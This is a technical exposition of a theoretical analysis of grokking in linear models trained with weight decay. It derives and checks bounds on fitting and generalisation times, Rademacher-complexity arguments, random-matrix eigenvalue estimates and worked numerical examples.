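Taking logarithms gives the bound on t₂. The 4 in its denominator comes from the inequality ln(1 − x) ≥ −2x, which is loose for small x. Xu and colleagues note in the appendix that when ηλ ≤ 0.01, a sharper inequality replaces 4ηλ with 2.02ηλ and almost doubles the guaranteed time.

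Subtracting the whole length of θ* can make the bound much weaker. In the example with two features, the starting weights (5, −1) have an unseen part of squared length 18. With c = 0.01 and θ* = (1, 1), the inequality guarantees bad predictions for about 10,300 steps, but the model takes about 37,500 steps to generalise. Here θ* lies entirely in the fitted direction, so its unseen part is zero. If we subtract only the length of that part, the inequality gives the correct 37,500.

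The subtraction is needed because the lower bound must hold for all targets and starting points, including those where the unseen starting weights point the same way as the unseen part of the target. In the earlier variant with θ* = (2, 0), this alignment makes the population loss dip below 0.01 near step 10,300. Such alignment is very unlikely in a model with thousands of unseen directions, because random starting weights are nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector. Without alignment, the squared length of the unseen part of θ* adds to the squared distance between θₜ and θ*, so a larger target usually doesn't make generalisation happen earlier, even though it lowers the theorem's bound.

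### The final model predicts well

It remains to show that the ridge solution θ_λ has a small population loss. Its training loss is at most (λ/2)‖θ*‖², but θ_λ depends on the training examples, so its loss on them may be misleadingly low. Theorem 4.6 deals with this by considering every weight vector of length at most ‖θ*‖, a set that does not depend on the data. If the training loss is a good guide to the population loss for all of these vectors at once, it is a good guide for θ_λ too, because ‖θ_λ‖ ≤ ‖θ*‖.

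The tool for this is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. For each training example, toss a fair coin to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1. Then find the function f in the class for which

(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ)

is largest. The complexity is the average of this maximum over all coin tosses. Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, gives two extreme cases. A class with a single function has complexity 0, since one function agrees with random signs as often as it disagrees. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training examples has complexity 1.

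We can relate random signs to new data by imagining a second sample of n fresh examples, called a ghost sample. On average, the largest gap between population loss and training loss within the class is no greater than the largest gap between the losses on the ghost sample and the training sample. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th training example with the i-th ghost example doesn't change the average largest gap between their losses. The swap does reverse the sign of the i-th term in the difference between the two losses, so we can attach a random sign to every term without changing the average. Bounding the terms from each sample separately then shows that the average largest gap between population loss and training loss is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

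For linear functions of limited length, the complexity is easy to calculate. If ‖θ‖ ≤ B, the best match to the signs is a weight vector of length B that points along Σᵢσᵢφ(xᵢ). The maximum is therefore B/n times the length of that sum. When we average the squared length over the coin tosses, the products of different terms cancel and only Σᵢ‖φ(xᵢ)‖² = nR remains. Since the average of a length is at most the square root of the average squared length, the complexity is at most

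B√(R/n) ≤ Bb/√n.

The number of features does not appear. A model with far more features than examples can thus generalise, provided its weights are short.

This is the complexity of the predictions, while the argument needs that of the losses. Sutherland proves a standard result, Talagrand's contraction lemma, for the conversion: if the loss changes at most M times as fast as the prediction, its complexity is at most M times as large. The squared error has no such limit in general, because its slope grows with the error. Here, however, both the predictions and the labels have size at most b‖θ*‖. The error is then at most 2b‖θ*‖, and the slope of its square is at most 4b‖θ*‖. With B = ‖θ*‖, the average largest gap is at most

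2 · 4b‖θ*‖ · b‖θ*‖/√n = 8b²‖θ*‖²/√n.

One more step turns this average into a statement about a particular training set. A squared error is at most 4b²‖θ*‖², so replacing a single training example changes the largest gap by at most 4b²‖θ*‖²/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits the random variation of any quantity that depends only slightly on each example, then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

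L(θ_λ) ≤ 2Lₙ(θ_λ) + (8 + √(8 ln(1/δ))) · b²‖θ*‖²/√n.

The factor of 2 before the training loss only compensates for the one half in its definition. The last term is below ε when n is of order b⁴‖θ*‖⁴/ε², which is the theorem's condition on the number of examples. Since 2Lₙ(θ_λ) is at most λ‖θ*‖², a small λ keeps the other term small. Gradient descent converges to θ_λ, so the population loss eventually comes as close to L(θ_λ) as desired and stays there. (Xu and colleagues divide ε among these contributions, and their constants are larger than the ones above.)

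The same calculation gives no useful guarantee when the model has just fit the training data. Weight decay has hardly shortened the unseen part of the weights by then, and its squared length is still near (m − n)ν² or above. This is several times ‖θ*‖² under the theorem's conditions and can be thousands of times as large. Many weight vectors of that length or shorter fit the training data but predict badly. Weight decay eventually brings the weights into a much smaller set, where a low training loss reliably indicates good predictions.

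### How many examples the theorem needs

With b‖θ*‖ = 1 and ε = δ = 0.01, the last term of the bound above falls to ε only at about two million examples. The constants in the published proof of Theorem 4.6 require at least 120 million. Over-parameterisation then requires the number of features to exceed the number of examples. Only the guarantee of eventual generalisation depends on the sample-size condition. Theorems 4.4 and 4.5 have no minimum sample size, so fast fitting and persistent bad predictions can occur with very few examples. The generalisation guarantee does not cover such small training sets, which may or may not lead to a good final model.

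The fourth power of ‖θ*‖ and the square of ε come from the proof's contraction argument, which bounds the slope of the squared loss in terms of the largest possible prediction. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) consider this approach in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* and call the result "very disappointing". They point out that the slope is small wherever the loss is small. The squared error e² has slope 2e, so a model with errors near 0.1 has a slope near 0.2, even if other models in the class have much larger errors. The contraction argument uses the steepest slope in the whole class, although the proof only concerns models that already fit the data.

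Srebro and colleagues consider only models with a small training loss. When some model in the class has zero population loss, they obtain a gap of order b²‖θ*‖²/n, up to logarithmic factors. A realisable target satisfies this condition because θ* has zero population loss. The number of examples then only has to be of order b²‖θ*‖²/ε. Doubling the target norm requires about four times as many examples instead of 16 times as many, and halving ε requires about twice as many instead of four times as many.

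Under this bound, the required number of examples grows more slowly but is not necessarily smaller in ordinary cases. Srebro and colleagues say only that their numerical constant is at most 100,000, and their bound also contains the cube of ln n. With a constant that large, the bound would not lower the requirement of two million examples in the case above. The slower growth still matters for interpreting Theorem 4.2, because it shows that the condition n ≥ b⁴‖θ*‖⁴/ε² does not mark the boundary between models that grok and models that never generalise.

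### An upper estimate for the generalisation time

Xu and colleagues prove that the model eventually generalises, but they bound t₂ only from below. The contraction toward the ridge solution gives an upper estimate. The derivation below is not in their paper.

Under the theorem's condition on η, each component of zₜ shrinks by a factor between 0 and 1 − ηλ per step, so

‖θₜ − θ_λ‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)ᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_λ‖.

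The square root of the population loss obeys the triangle inequality, because it is the length of θ − θ* as weighted by Σ. With s_max for the largest eigenvalue of Σ, this gives

√L(θₜ) ≤ √s_max · (1 − ηλ)ᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_λ‖ + √L(θ_λ).

Suppose that the ridge solution predicts well enough that L(θ_λ) < c. The right-hand side falls to √c, and stays below it afterwards, once t reaches

ln( s_max‖θ₀ − θ_λ‖² / (√c − √L(θ_λ))² ) / (2ηλ).

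Rounded up to a whole step, this is an upper bound on t₂. We can simplify it by using ‖θ₀ − θ_λ‖ ≤ 2‖θ₀‖ and s_max ≤ b². If L(θ_λ) is at most c/4, then

t₂ ≤ 1 + ln(16b²‖θ₀‖²/c) / (2ηλ).

This is the bound on t₁ with λ in place of h_min, apart from the constants and the threshold. Together with Theorem 4.2, it shows that t₂ is of order 1/(ηλ), up to logarithmic factors, so the growth of the delay as λ shrinks is not just a product of a loose lower bound. The assumption L(θ_λ) < c is necessary because, if the ridge solution has a population loss above c, the model may never reach the threshold or may cross it only briefly.

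A more precise estimate is possible once the fitted part has converged, because every unseen component shrinks by the same factor. Let V = θ⊥,₀ᵀΣθ⊥,₀ be the population loss that the unseen starting weights would cause on their own if the target were zero. After the fast phase, the error consists of the fixed difference θ_λ − θ* and the shrinking vector (1 − ηλ)ᵗθ⊥,₀. Applying the triangle inequality in both directions places t₂ between approximately

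ln( V/(√c + √L(θ_λ))² ) / (2ηλ) and ln( V/(√c − √L(θ_λ))² ) / (2ηλ),

unless the loss happens to dip below c while the model is still fitting the data. If L(θ_λ) is a hundredth of c, these two limits are only about 0.2/(ηλ) steps apart. This estimate does not contain s_min, so a feature combination that is zero for every input does not spoil it.

In the two-feature example with θ* = (1, 1), the simple contraction bound gives about 38,100 steps. The refined estimate places t₂ between about 37,400 and 37,550, and the actual value is close to 37,480. For a zero target, L(θ_λ) = 0 and both limits equal ln(V/c)/(2ηλ). With the settings of the earlier 10,000-feature run, V is about 0.99 and the formula gives the 229,800 steps found there.

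Kim derives the same order of magnitude differently. Without momentum, Kim's formula for the late phase gives about ln(B/ε′)/(2ηλ) steps, where B is half of V under Kim's definition of the population loss and ε′ is the permitted excess over the ridge solution's loss. The formula requires the population loss at θ_λ to have no slope along the unseen directions that affect new predictions. If there is a slope, the excess contains a term that shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step rather than (1 − ηλ)², so reaching a very small excess can take about twice as long. The excess can also be negative, in which case the population loss rises toward its final value. The two-sided estimate above does not need this condition because it uses a fixed threshold c above L(θ_λ). *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), a later paper on networks that learn features, also notes the agreement, listing the bounds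 of Xu and colleagues beside Kim's result and its 1/(ηλ) scaling.

### What each setting changes

The bounds separate the influences on the two times:

| Quantity | Effect on t₁ | Effect on t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | Proportional to 1/η | Proportional to 1/η |
| Smallest nonzero eigenvalue h_min | Upper bound proportional to 1/h_min | None on the slow rate |
| Weight decay λ | Very little while λ is well below h_min | Approximately proportional to 1/λ |
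| Initialisation scale ν² | Logarithmic | Logarithmic, with a much larger coefficient |
| Target norm ‖θ*‖ | None on the rate | None on the rate; appears in a logarithm |

Changing the learning rate does not remove the delay, because it affects both times almost equally. In the two-feature example, halving η from 0.1 to 0.05 raises t₁ from 11 to 25 and t₂ from about 37,500 to about 75,000. Their ratio changes only because 0.1 is a fairly large learning rate for the fitted direction. At smaller learning rates the ratio is nearly constant, and ηt is the natural measure of training time. The condition η < 1/(λ + b²) also limits how much a larger learning rate can shorten the delay. Even at the highest rate the theorem allows, the lower bound on t₂ is at least b²/(4λ) times the logarithm in that bound.

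The spectrum of the training features determines how long fitting takes. Xu and colleagues do not give a general formula for t₁ in terms of n and m, because h_min depends on the distribution of the features. For independent normal features of equal variance, the finite-size bound for normal matrices used earlier for the zero target gives a quantitative bound on h_min, although Xu and colleagues say they know of none even in this case. The bound on t₁ can be far too high when a few eigenvalues are tiny. Directions with eigenvalues below τ together contribute at most τ‖z₀‖²/2 to the first term of the expanded training loss. If that is small compared with ε, the model can reach the training threshold without fitting those directions.

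The initialisation scale appears inside both logarithms, but their coefficients are very different. Doubling ν² adds about 0.35/(ηλ) steps to t₂ and at most about 0.35/(ηh_min) to t₁. In the run with 10,000 features and a zero target, this means nearly 35,000 more steps before generalisation and at most 43 more before fitting.

The target norm does not affect either rate, because θ* does not appear in the matrix that multiplies zₜ at each step. It matters mainly through the theorem's conditions, and only relative to the other scales, because the change of units described above leaves ‖θ*‖²/ν² and ‖θ*‖²/ε unchanged. A larger target can lengthen the delay indirectly, because the theorem requires the weight decay λ to be at most of order ε/‖θ*‖². Doubling the target norm at a fixed ε therefore lowers the highest permitted λ by a factor of four, and training at that limit makes t₂ roughly four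 times as long.

This gives two ways to shorten the delay, raising λ and lowering ν². Xu and colleagues conclude that tuning such settings can remove grokking without changing the architecture or the training algorithm. Raising λ makes the unseen weights decay faster, but it also moves the ridge solution further from the labels, which is why the theorem limits λ in terms of ε. Lowering ν² leaves less unseen weight to decay and doesn't change the ridge solution. For a noise-free target and fixed features, small starting weights therefore shorten the delay without making the final model worse.

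## Evenly spread Gaussian features: predicted and measured times

The general theorem does not give the delay in steps, because its bounds contain two quantities that depend on the features, h_min and s_min. To obtain explicit numbers, Xu and colleagues return to the features of their zero-target run, independent normal variables with variance 1/m, which in these experiments are simply the inputs. Since Σ = I/m, s_min is 1/m and the population loss is

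L(θ) = ‖θ − θ*‖²/m.

### The explicit bounds

With the same threshold ε for both losses and ηλ ≤ 0.01, the theorem's bounds become equation (8) of the paper:

t₁ ≤ ln(14mν²/ε) / (2ηh_min) and t₂ ≥ ln( (m − n)ν² / (8mε) ) / (2.02ηλ).

The general bound on t₁ has 6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε inside its logarithm, where b is the greatest length of a feature vector. For Gaussian features, the squared length of a feature vector averages 1, and the squared length of the starting weight vector averages mν². Xu and colleagues allow each to exceed its average by up to half, which gives a coefficient of 6 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 13.5. They round this up to 14.

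Strictly speaking, no finite b works for every input, because normal variables are unbounded. This doesn't affect t₁, since the training-loss theorem uses only R, the average squared length of the training feature vectors. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, R is typically within half a per cent of 1.

The general bound on t₂ contains the term (√(c/s_min) + ‖θ*‖)², which becomes (√(mε) + ‖θ*‖)² here. If ‖θ*‖² is at most mε, this term is at most 4mε. The chi-squared argument contributes another factor of 2, which gives the 8 in equation (8).

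The bound on t₂ barely depends on the number of examples or features when m is much larger than n, because (m − n)/m is then close to 1. The bound on t₁ still contains h_min, which depends on both.

### The smallest nonzero eigenvalue

The nonzero eigenvalues of G = ΦᵀΦ/n are those of the n-by-n matrix ΦΦᵀ, divided by n. Each entry of ΦΦᵀ is the inner product of two training feature vectors. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and the others are random with typical size 1/√m, or about 0.03 for m = 1,000 features. If the vectors were exactly perpendicular, all n eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ would be 1 and every fitted direction would have h = 1/n. The small overlaps between many vectors spread the eigenvalues out.

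The Marchenko–Pastur law, which gave the range of eigenvalues in the zero-target run, describes this spread when n and m both grow and their ratio stays fixed. For m > n, the eigenvalues x of ΦΦᵀ have density

√((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2π(n/m)x)

between x₋ = (1 − √(n/m))² and x₊ = (1 + √(n/m))². Xu and colleagues write the lower limit as γ⁻¹(1 − √γ)² with γ = m/n, which is the same number. Dividing by n gives

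h_min ≈ (1 − √(n/m))²/n.

The law only describes the proportion of eigenvalues in each interval, so a few eigenvalues could lie below the lower limit. The Bai–Yin law rules this out asymptotically when the entries have a finite fourth moment.

Both laws describe infinitely large matrices, so Xu and colleagues leave h_min in equation (8). An exact formula for finite n and m is hard to obtain. In *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, Ma (2012) says the smallest eigenvalue's distribution is difficult to evaluate exactly, even for independent standard normal entries.

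Ma proves that the logarithm of the smallest eigenvalue, suitably shifted and scaled, approaches a known distribution, and bounds how fast the error shrinks. In simulations with 40,000 matrices of size 400 by 100, using that distribution as an approximation gave probabilities within about 0.4 percentage points of the observed ones. For n = 100 and m = 1,000, the approximation gives the smallest eigenvalue of ΦΦᵀ a median of 0.480 and a 98 per cent range of 0.451 to 0.504. The Marchenko–Pastur limit is 0.468, so using it here causes an error of only a few per cent.

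The finite-size bound for normal matrices in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* involves no approximation and puts the smallest eigenvalue above 0.314 with probability at least 99.9 per cent. *The smallest singular value of a random rectangular matrix* (2008) proves a bound for all independent and identically distributed entries with tails no heavier than those of a normal variable, not only normal ones. In our scaling, the square root of the smallest eigenvalue is at least of order 1 − √((n − 1)/m) for all n and m. The constants depend on the distribution, so this result does not directly give a number of steps.

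### The default setting

The experiments use n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, λ = 0.0001 and η = 1, with both thresholds at 0.01 and a target norm of 1. The learning rate is too large for the general theorem, which requires η < 0.67 when b² = 1.5. The training-loss theorem only requires η < 1/(λ + h_max), which is about 57 here, so its bound still applies.

The Marchenko–Pastur limit gives h_min = 0.00468. Equation (8) then gives

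t₁ ≤ ln(1,400,000) / (2 × 0.00468) ≈ 1,510

and

t₂ ≥ ln(11.25) / (2.02 × 0.0001) ≈ 11,980.

The first number would be about 1,480 with Ma's median for the eigenvalue and about 2,250 with the rigorous 99.9 per cent bound. In every case, the theory predicts a delay of more than 9,000 steps.

We can also estimate the times directly. After the fast phase, the unseen starting weights contribute about 0.9(1 − ηλ)²ᵗ to the population loss, because their squared length starts near (m − n)ν² = 900. The ridge solution's own loss adds about 0.0009. The two parts add up to 0.01 when

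t₂ ≈ ln(0.9/0.0091) / (2 × 0.0001) ≈ 22,970.

The random starting weights shift this by about 260 steps from run to run. Averaging the training loss over the Marchenko–Pastur law gives t₁ ≈ 210, so the actual delay is about 22,800 steps.

The bound on t₂ is only about half the estimate, mainly because the factor of 8 inside the logarithm lowers the bound by ln(8)/(2ηλ), or about 10,400 steps. We can easily recover some of these steps by putting ‖θ*‖ = 1 into the general bound instead of replacing the whole bracket with 4mε, which raises the guaranteed time to about 16,100 steps.

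The bound on t₁ is about seven times the estimate because it treats every fitted direction as if it were the slowest and uses the length of all the starting weights, not just the fitted ones.

### Changing one setting at a time

Xu and colleagues varied λ, n, m and ν² in turn and plotted the measured times next to the bounds in equation (8). The measured times followed the same trends as the bounds in all four experiments:

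- Lower weight decay delayed generalisation, with t₂ proportional to 1/λ.
- Fewer training examples lengthened the delay by making the model fit sooner.
- More features had little effect on either time.
- A larger initialisation scale raised both times logarithmically.

The calculations below show the size of these effects. Each row changes one default setting, and the bounds use the Marchenko–Pastur value of h_min.

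| Setting | Upper bound on t₁ | Estimated t₁ | Lower bound on t₂ | Estimated t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,510 | 210 | 11,980 | 22,970 |
| λ = 0.001 | 1,510 | 190 | 1,200 | 2,300 |
| λ = 0.00001 | 1,510 | 210 | 119,800 | 229,700 |
| n = 50 | 590 | 100 | 12,250 | 23,270 |
| n = 200 | 4,630 | 450 | 11,400 | 22,330 |
| m = 10,000 | 1,020 | 190 | 12,450 | 23,020 |
| ν² = 0.1 | 1,270 | 80 | 580 | 11,460 |
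| ν² = 10 | 1,760 | 370 | 23,380 | 34,480 |

The sample size n affects t₁ because the training loss is an average over examples. The feature vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the gradient along each one comes almost entirely from a single example, and averaging divides it by n. Doubling n therefore roughly doubles the time needed to fit each example.

In this model, halving the data from 100 examples to 50 halves the fitting time and increases the time to generalise by about 1 per cent. In the 2022 experiments on arithmetic tables, removing training data made generalisation happen much later but left the fitting time within the same range. The delay between fitting and generalisation grows in both cases, but for different reasons, so this model does not explain the effect of dataset size in the networks used in those experiments.

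The number of features, m, has little effect only when it is well above the number of examples, n. As m approaches n, the lower limit (1 − √(n/m))² falls toward zero and fitting becomes slow along some directions. With n = 100 and m = 200, the bound on t₁ is about 7,300.

In the table's λ = 0.001 and ν² = 0.1 rows, the lower bound on t₂ is below the upper bound on t₁. Equation (8) therefore does not guarantee a delay in either row, although the estimated delays are about 2,100 and 11,400 steps, respectively. With the other settings at their defaults, the equation guarantees a delay only when λ is below about 0.0008.

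### A model that always answers zero passes the test

In these experiments, a low population loss is weak evidence that the model has learned the target. The true function θ*·φ(x) has an average square of ‖θ*‖²/m = 0.001, so its values are typically about 0.03 in size, compared with about 1 for the untrained model's outputs. A loss of 0.01, the threshold used, corresponds to errors of about 0.1, three times the size of the true values. A model that outputs zero for every input would meet this threshold, with a population loss of 0.001.

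The final model's loss is only slightly lower than that of the zero function, which statisticians call the null risk. Hastie and colleagues show that for isotropic features and noise-free labels, the minimum-norm interpolator has a loss equal to 1 − n/m times the null risk. For normal features, their argument relies on symmetry. The n-dimensional row space of Φ has a completely random orientation, so on average it contains a share n/m of the squared length of any fixed vector, including θ*. The rest of θ* lies in the unseen directions, where the minimum-norm interpolator has no component. They also prove the same limit for independent entries that are not normal, provided the entries have slightly more than four finite moments.

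At the default setting, the ridge solution is almost identical to the minimum-norm interpolator, and its population loss is about 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. The 100 training examples therefore reduce the error by 10 per cent compared with always predicting zero.

The population loss starts at about 1.001, is still about 0.87 when the training loss reaches its threshold, and ends at 0.0009. Almost all of the decline comes from removing the random starting weights. Learning the target improves the loss by only about 0.0001, during the early fitting phase, when the fitted part of the weights approaches the fitted part of θ*. The late phase only shrinks unseen starting weights, which contain no information about the target.

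Xu and colleagues describe grokking in their setting as a change from a misspecified to a well-specified prior, where a prior is a built-in preference for some weights over others among those that fit the data. The initial preference is for weights close to their random starting values in the unseen directions. Weight decay later replaces it with a preference for short weight vectors. With isotropic features and a target this small, the preference for short weight vectors is enough to pass the test without any data.

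The derivation of equation (8) assumes that the zero function's risk (the null risk), ‖θ*‖²/m, is at most ε, because simplifying the bound on t₂ requires ‖θ*‖² ≤ mε.

With a larger target, the zero function would fail, but the trained model usually would too. If ‖θ*‖² = 1,000, the correct answers are as large as the untrained model's outputs. The null risk is then 1 and the final loss is about 0.9, so the model memorises and never generalises. With n/m = 0.1, the final model passes and the zero function fails only when the null risk is between 0.01 and about 0.0111, which means ‖θ*‖² is between 10 and 11.1. Moving n closer to m would widen this range but make fitting slower.

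### The sample-size condition does not exclude this

One might expect the general theorem to avoid the problem by requiring many training examples. For isotropic features, its condition has the opposite effect. The condition requires n to be at least b⁴‖θ*‖⁴/ε², times a constant and a logarithm that together exceed 1 in the published proof. Taking square roots gives

b²‖θ*‖² ≤ ε√n.

The m eigenvalues of Σ add up to at most b², so when they are all equal, each is at most b²/m. The null risk is therefore

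L(0) ≤ b²‖θ*‖²/m ≤ ε√n/m < ε/√n,

where the last step uses m > n. So whenever an over-parameterised model with isotropic features satisfies the theorem's sample-size condition, the zero function has a population loss below ε. In fact, it is below ε by a factor of at least √n. A larger training set doesn't help, because over-parameterisation then requires more features as well, and the theorem's limit on ‖θ*‖ makes the target an ever smaller function.

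This argument depends on the eigenvalues being equal. If a few eigenvalues of Σ are much larger than the rest and the target lies in those directions, the null risk can stay well above ε. The theorem's guarantee of eventual generalisation is therefore nearly trivial in the isotropic case, but not in general.

The experiments do not test that guarantee either, because they use far too few examples (n = 100 by default). With b² = 1.5, ‖θ*‖ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the condition requires n to be at least 22,500, ignoring constants. The constants in the published proof raise this to about 276 million for a failure probability of 1 per cent.

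The model still passes, because along each eigenvector of G, the component of the ridge solution lies between zero and the corresponding component of θ*. The ridge solution is therefore never further from θ* than the zero vector is. When Σ is a multiple of the identity, this means that its population loss never exceeds the null risk, for any number of examples.

### What the measured times still establish

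The target does not affect either rate, so the experiments are still a fair test of how long fitting and forgetting take. The trends above agree with the predictions.

These experiments add little evidence about nonzero targets, however, because their labels differ only slightly from those in the zero-target case. Replacing the target with zero would lower the estimated t₂ from 22,970 to about 22,500, a difference of 2 per cent.

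Kim tests the slow rate more directly in another synthetic linear model by rescaling the unseen part of the weights, which leaves every training prediction unchanged. The delay shifts by the logarithm of the scaling factor, as the theory predicts without any fitted parameters.

The threshold for the training loss is also loose. The zero function has a training loss of about 0.0005, so at t₁ the model's training errors are still several times as large as the labels. But the model's training loss falls below that of the zero function after about 425 steps and keeps falling, so memorisation would still come early in training under a stricter definition.

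A stricter test makes a larger difference for the population loss. If the model has to predict better than the zero function, the contribution of the unseen starting weights must fall from 0.9 to about 0.0001. This takes ln(9,000)/(2ηλ) steps, or about 45,500, twice as long as reaching the original threshold. This time is also proportional to 1/λ.

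## Uneven feature spectra: when the late model has learned the target

With evenly spread features, the trained model ends up hardly better than a function that always returns zero. But a small training set may be enough to learn a target that lies in directions where errors add much more to the loss than errors in other directions do. To calculate what happens, we need a loss formula that treats the directions separately.

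### The loss, direction by direction

Each training step applies a linear map to the weights and adds a constant. The weights at step t are therefore θ̄ₜ, the weights that the same training would have reached from zero, plus what remains of the random start.

θₜ = θ̄ₜ + (I − η(G + λI))ᵗθ₀

Now average the population loss over random starts, with the training set held fixed. The entries of θ₀ are independent and have mean zero, so the cross terms vanish:

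average L(θₜ) = L(θ̄ₜ) + ν² Σⱼ (1 − η(hⱼ + λ))²ᵗ cⱼ, with cⱼ = uⱼᵀΣuⱼ.

Here uⱼ is again an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue hⱼ. The number cⱼ is the average squared change in the prediction for a new input when the weights move one unit along uⱼ. The cⱼ add up to the trace of Σ.

The first term, the bias, depends on the target but not on the random start. Along uⱼ, the error of θ̄ₜ is the target's component multiplied by

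(λ + hⱼ(1 − η(hⱼ + λ))ᵗ) / (hⱼ + λ).

This factor starts at 1 and falls to λ/(hⱼ + λ) in a fitted direction. In an unseen direction it stays at 1, because the data contain no information about that part of the target. The second term depends on the random start but not on the target.

After the fast phase, only the unseen directions contribute noticeably to the second term, provided that every nonzero hⱼ is well above λ. The formula becomes

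average L(θₜ) ≈ L(θ_λ) + ν²(1 − ηλ)²ᵗ T,

where T is the trace of Σ over the unseen directions, meaning the sum of their costs. The starting weights thus produce a plateau of height ν²T that weight decay slowly removes. How well the model predicts afterwards depends on L(θ_λ) alone.

### Why the smallest eigenvalue gives a loose bound

The general theorem of Xu and colleagues replaces every cⱼ with s_min, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, so T in the formula above becomes (m − n)s_min. The two are equal for isotropic features but can differ greatly when the eigenvalues decay.

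Suppose the eigenvalues of Σ are 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, 1/m², with n = 100 and m = 10,000. Then (m − n)s_min is about 0.0001. But the sum of vᵀΣv over any m − n perpendicular unit vectors v is at least the sum of the m − n smallest eigenvalues, which is about 0.0099. The theorem therefore understates the plateau by a factor of at least about 100. Because t₂ depends on the logarithm of the plateau's height, this makes the bound on t₂ too low by at least about ln(100)/(2ηλ) ≈ 2.3/(ηλ) steps.

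Averages are a poor guide to a single run if a few directions dominate T. The unseen part of the loss is a sum of squared normal variables, weighted by the eigenvalues of Σ restricted to the unseen directions. Its relative standard deviation is √(2/R), where R is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If k of the weights are equal and the rest are zero, R is k. R is therefore the effective number of directions contributing to this part of the loss, and the plateau is predictable when R is large.

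### What a very small h_min does to the fitting time

An uneven spectrum can also make h_min very small, which makes the theorem's upper limit on t₁ very large. However, the model may reach the training threshold without fitting the slowest directions.

The same averaging as above makes this precise. The random start adds

(ν²/2) Σⱼ hⱼ(1 − η(hⱼ + λ))²ᵗ

to the average training loss. When η(hⱼ + λ) is at most 1, each term hⱼ(1 − η(hⱼ + λ))²ᵗ is at most hⱼe^(−2ηhⱼt), which never exceeds 1/(2eηt), whatever the eigenvalue. With at most n fitted directions, the whole contribution is at most nν²/(4eηt). It falls to ε no later than step

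nν²/(4eηε),

even if h_min is almost zero. (Xu and colleagues do not give this bound.) It grows like 1/ε rather than ln(1/ε), so it is useful for a loose threshold such as 0.01 and poor for a strict one. A model that has to fit its data to many decimal places does have to wait for the slowest direction.

Directions with small h can matter more for the population loss. If hⱼ is far below λ, the direction decays at almost the same rate as an unseen one and can in practice be treated as unseen. If hⱼ lies between λ and the larger eigenvalues, the random initialisation's component along that direction disappears at an intermediate time. A spectrum with many such directions produces a gradual decline instead of two well-separated phases.

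### One strong feature and many weak ones

When features come in only two sizes, the phases stay separate and we can calculate everything. The following example is a calculation, not a training run, and does not come from Xu and colleagues.

Suppose there is one strong feature, which equals +1/√2 or −1/√2 with equal probability and so has variance 1/2. There are also m weak features, each equal to +1/√(2m) or −1/√(2m) with equal probability, so each has variance 1/(2m). All the signs are independent. Every feature vector has length 1, with half of its squared length coming from the strong feature and half from the weak ones together. The target weights are 1 on the strong feature and 0 on the weak ones, so the correct answer is always about 0.71 or −0.71. A function that always returns zero has a population loss of 0.5.

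What does the model learn from n examples? For very small λ, it ends at the minimum-norm interpolator. Suppose this puts weight a on the strong feature. The weak features must then supply the remaining fraction 1 − a of every label. Their vectors for different examples are nearly perpendicular, each with squared length 1/2, so the shortest weights that do this have squared length n(1 − a)². The total is

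a² + n(1 − a)²,

and its minimum is at a = n/(n + 1). The strong feature wins because a single weight on it serves all the examples, while the weak features need separate weights for each one. With 100 examples, the model recovers 99 per cent of the target.

Now let n = 100, m = 10,000, λ = 0.00001, η = 0.9 and ν² = 1, with both thresholds at 0.01. The matrix G has one large eigenvalue, about 0.505, and 99 small ones between roughly 0.004 and 0.006. There are 9,901 unseen directions, and T is 0.49995. The losses below are averaged over random starts.

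| Step | Training loss | Population loss | Part due to the target | Part due to the starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.504 | 0.00007 | 0.504 |
| 357 | 0.010 | 0.497 | 0.00005 | 0.497 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.418 | 0.00005 | 0.418 |
| 100,000 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.083 | 0.00005 | 0.083 |
| 217,600 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.0100 | 0.00005 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000,000 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | below 10⁻⁸ |

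The memorisation time t₁ is about 357 steps and the generalisation time t₂ is about 217,600. Individual runs typically differ from these values by about 16 and 1,300 steps, respectively. The final population loss is about a ten-thousandth of the zero function's, so a model must now have learned the target to pass the test.

The plateau's height is ν²T, so doubling ν² would raise it from about 0.5 to about 1. The zero function's loss is also 0.5, but this is a coincidence.

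The fourth column of the table complicates the usual description of grokking as late learning. The model learns the target within about ten steps, long before it fits the training data. Started from zero, it would have a population loss below 0.01 at step 4. For the next 200,000 steps, the weights already contain the correct answer, but the random outputs of the unseen directions mask it. The late phase removes these outputs, and the model learns nothing more about the target. The same happens in the isotropic case, but here a useful model remains afterwards.

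### Comparing the example with the theorem

The example meets the theorem's conditions on η, λ and the number of features, so both time bounds apply. The theorem bounds the fitting time above by about 2,140 steps, while the bound without h_min gives about 1,020. It bounds the generalisation time below by 85,300 steps, or by 169,000 with the sharper constant for small ηλ. The true generalisation time is only about 30 per cent above 169,000. Using the smallest eigenvalue loosens the bound little here because nearly all the unseen directions have exactly that eigenvalue.

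Adding one more feature that always equals +0.0001 or −0.0001 breaks that agreement. The new feature changes T by 0.00000001 and t₂ by less than one step, but it lowers s_min to 0.00000001. The theorem then guarantees any delay only if there are at least eight million more features than examples.

The example falls far short of the theorem's sample-size condition, which again requires at least 120 million training examples. Its final loss is close to 1/(2(n + 1)²), so seven training examples are enough to bring the loss below 0.01. Uniform convergence has to cover every weight vector of length 1, including those that use the weak features, whereas this calculation covers only one target in the best possible position.

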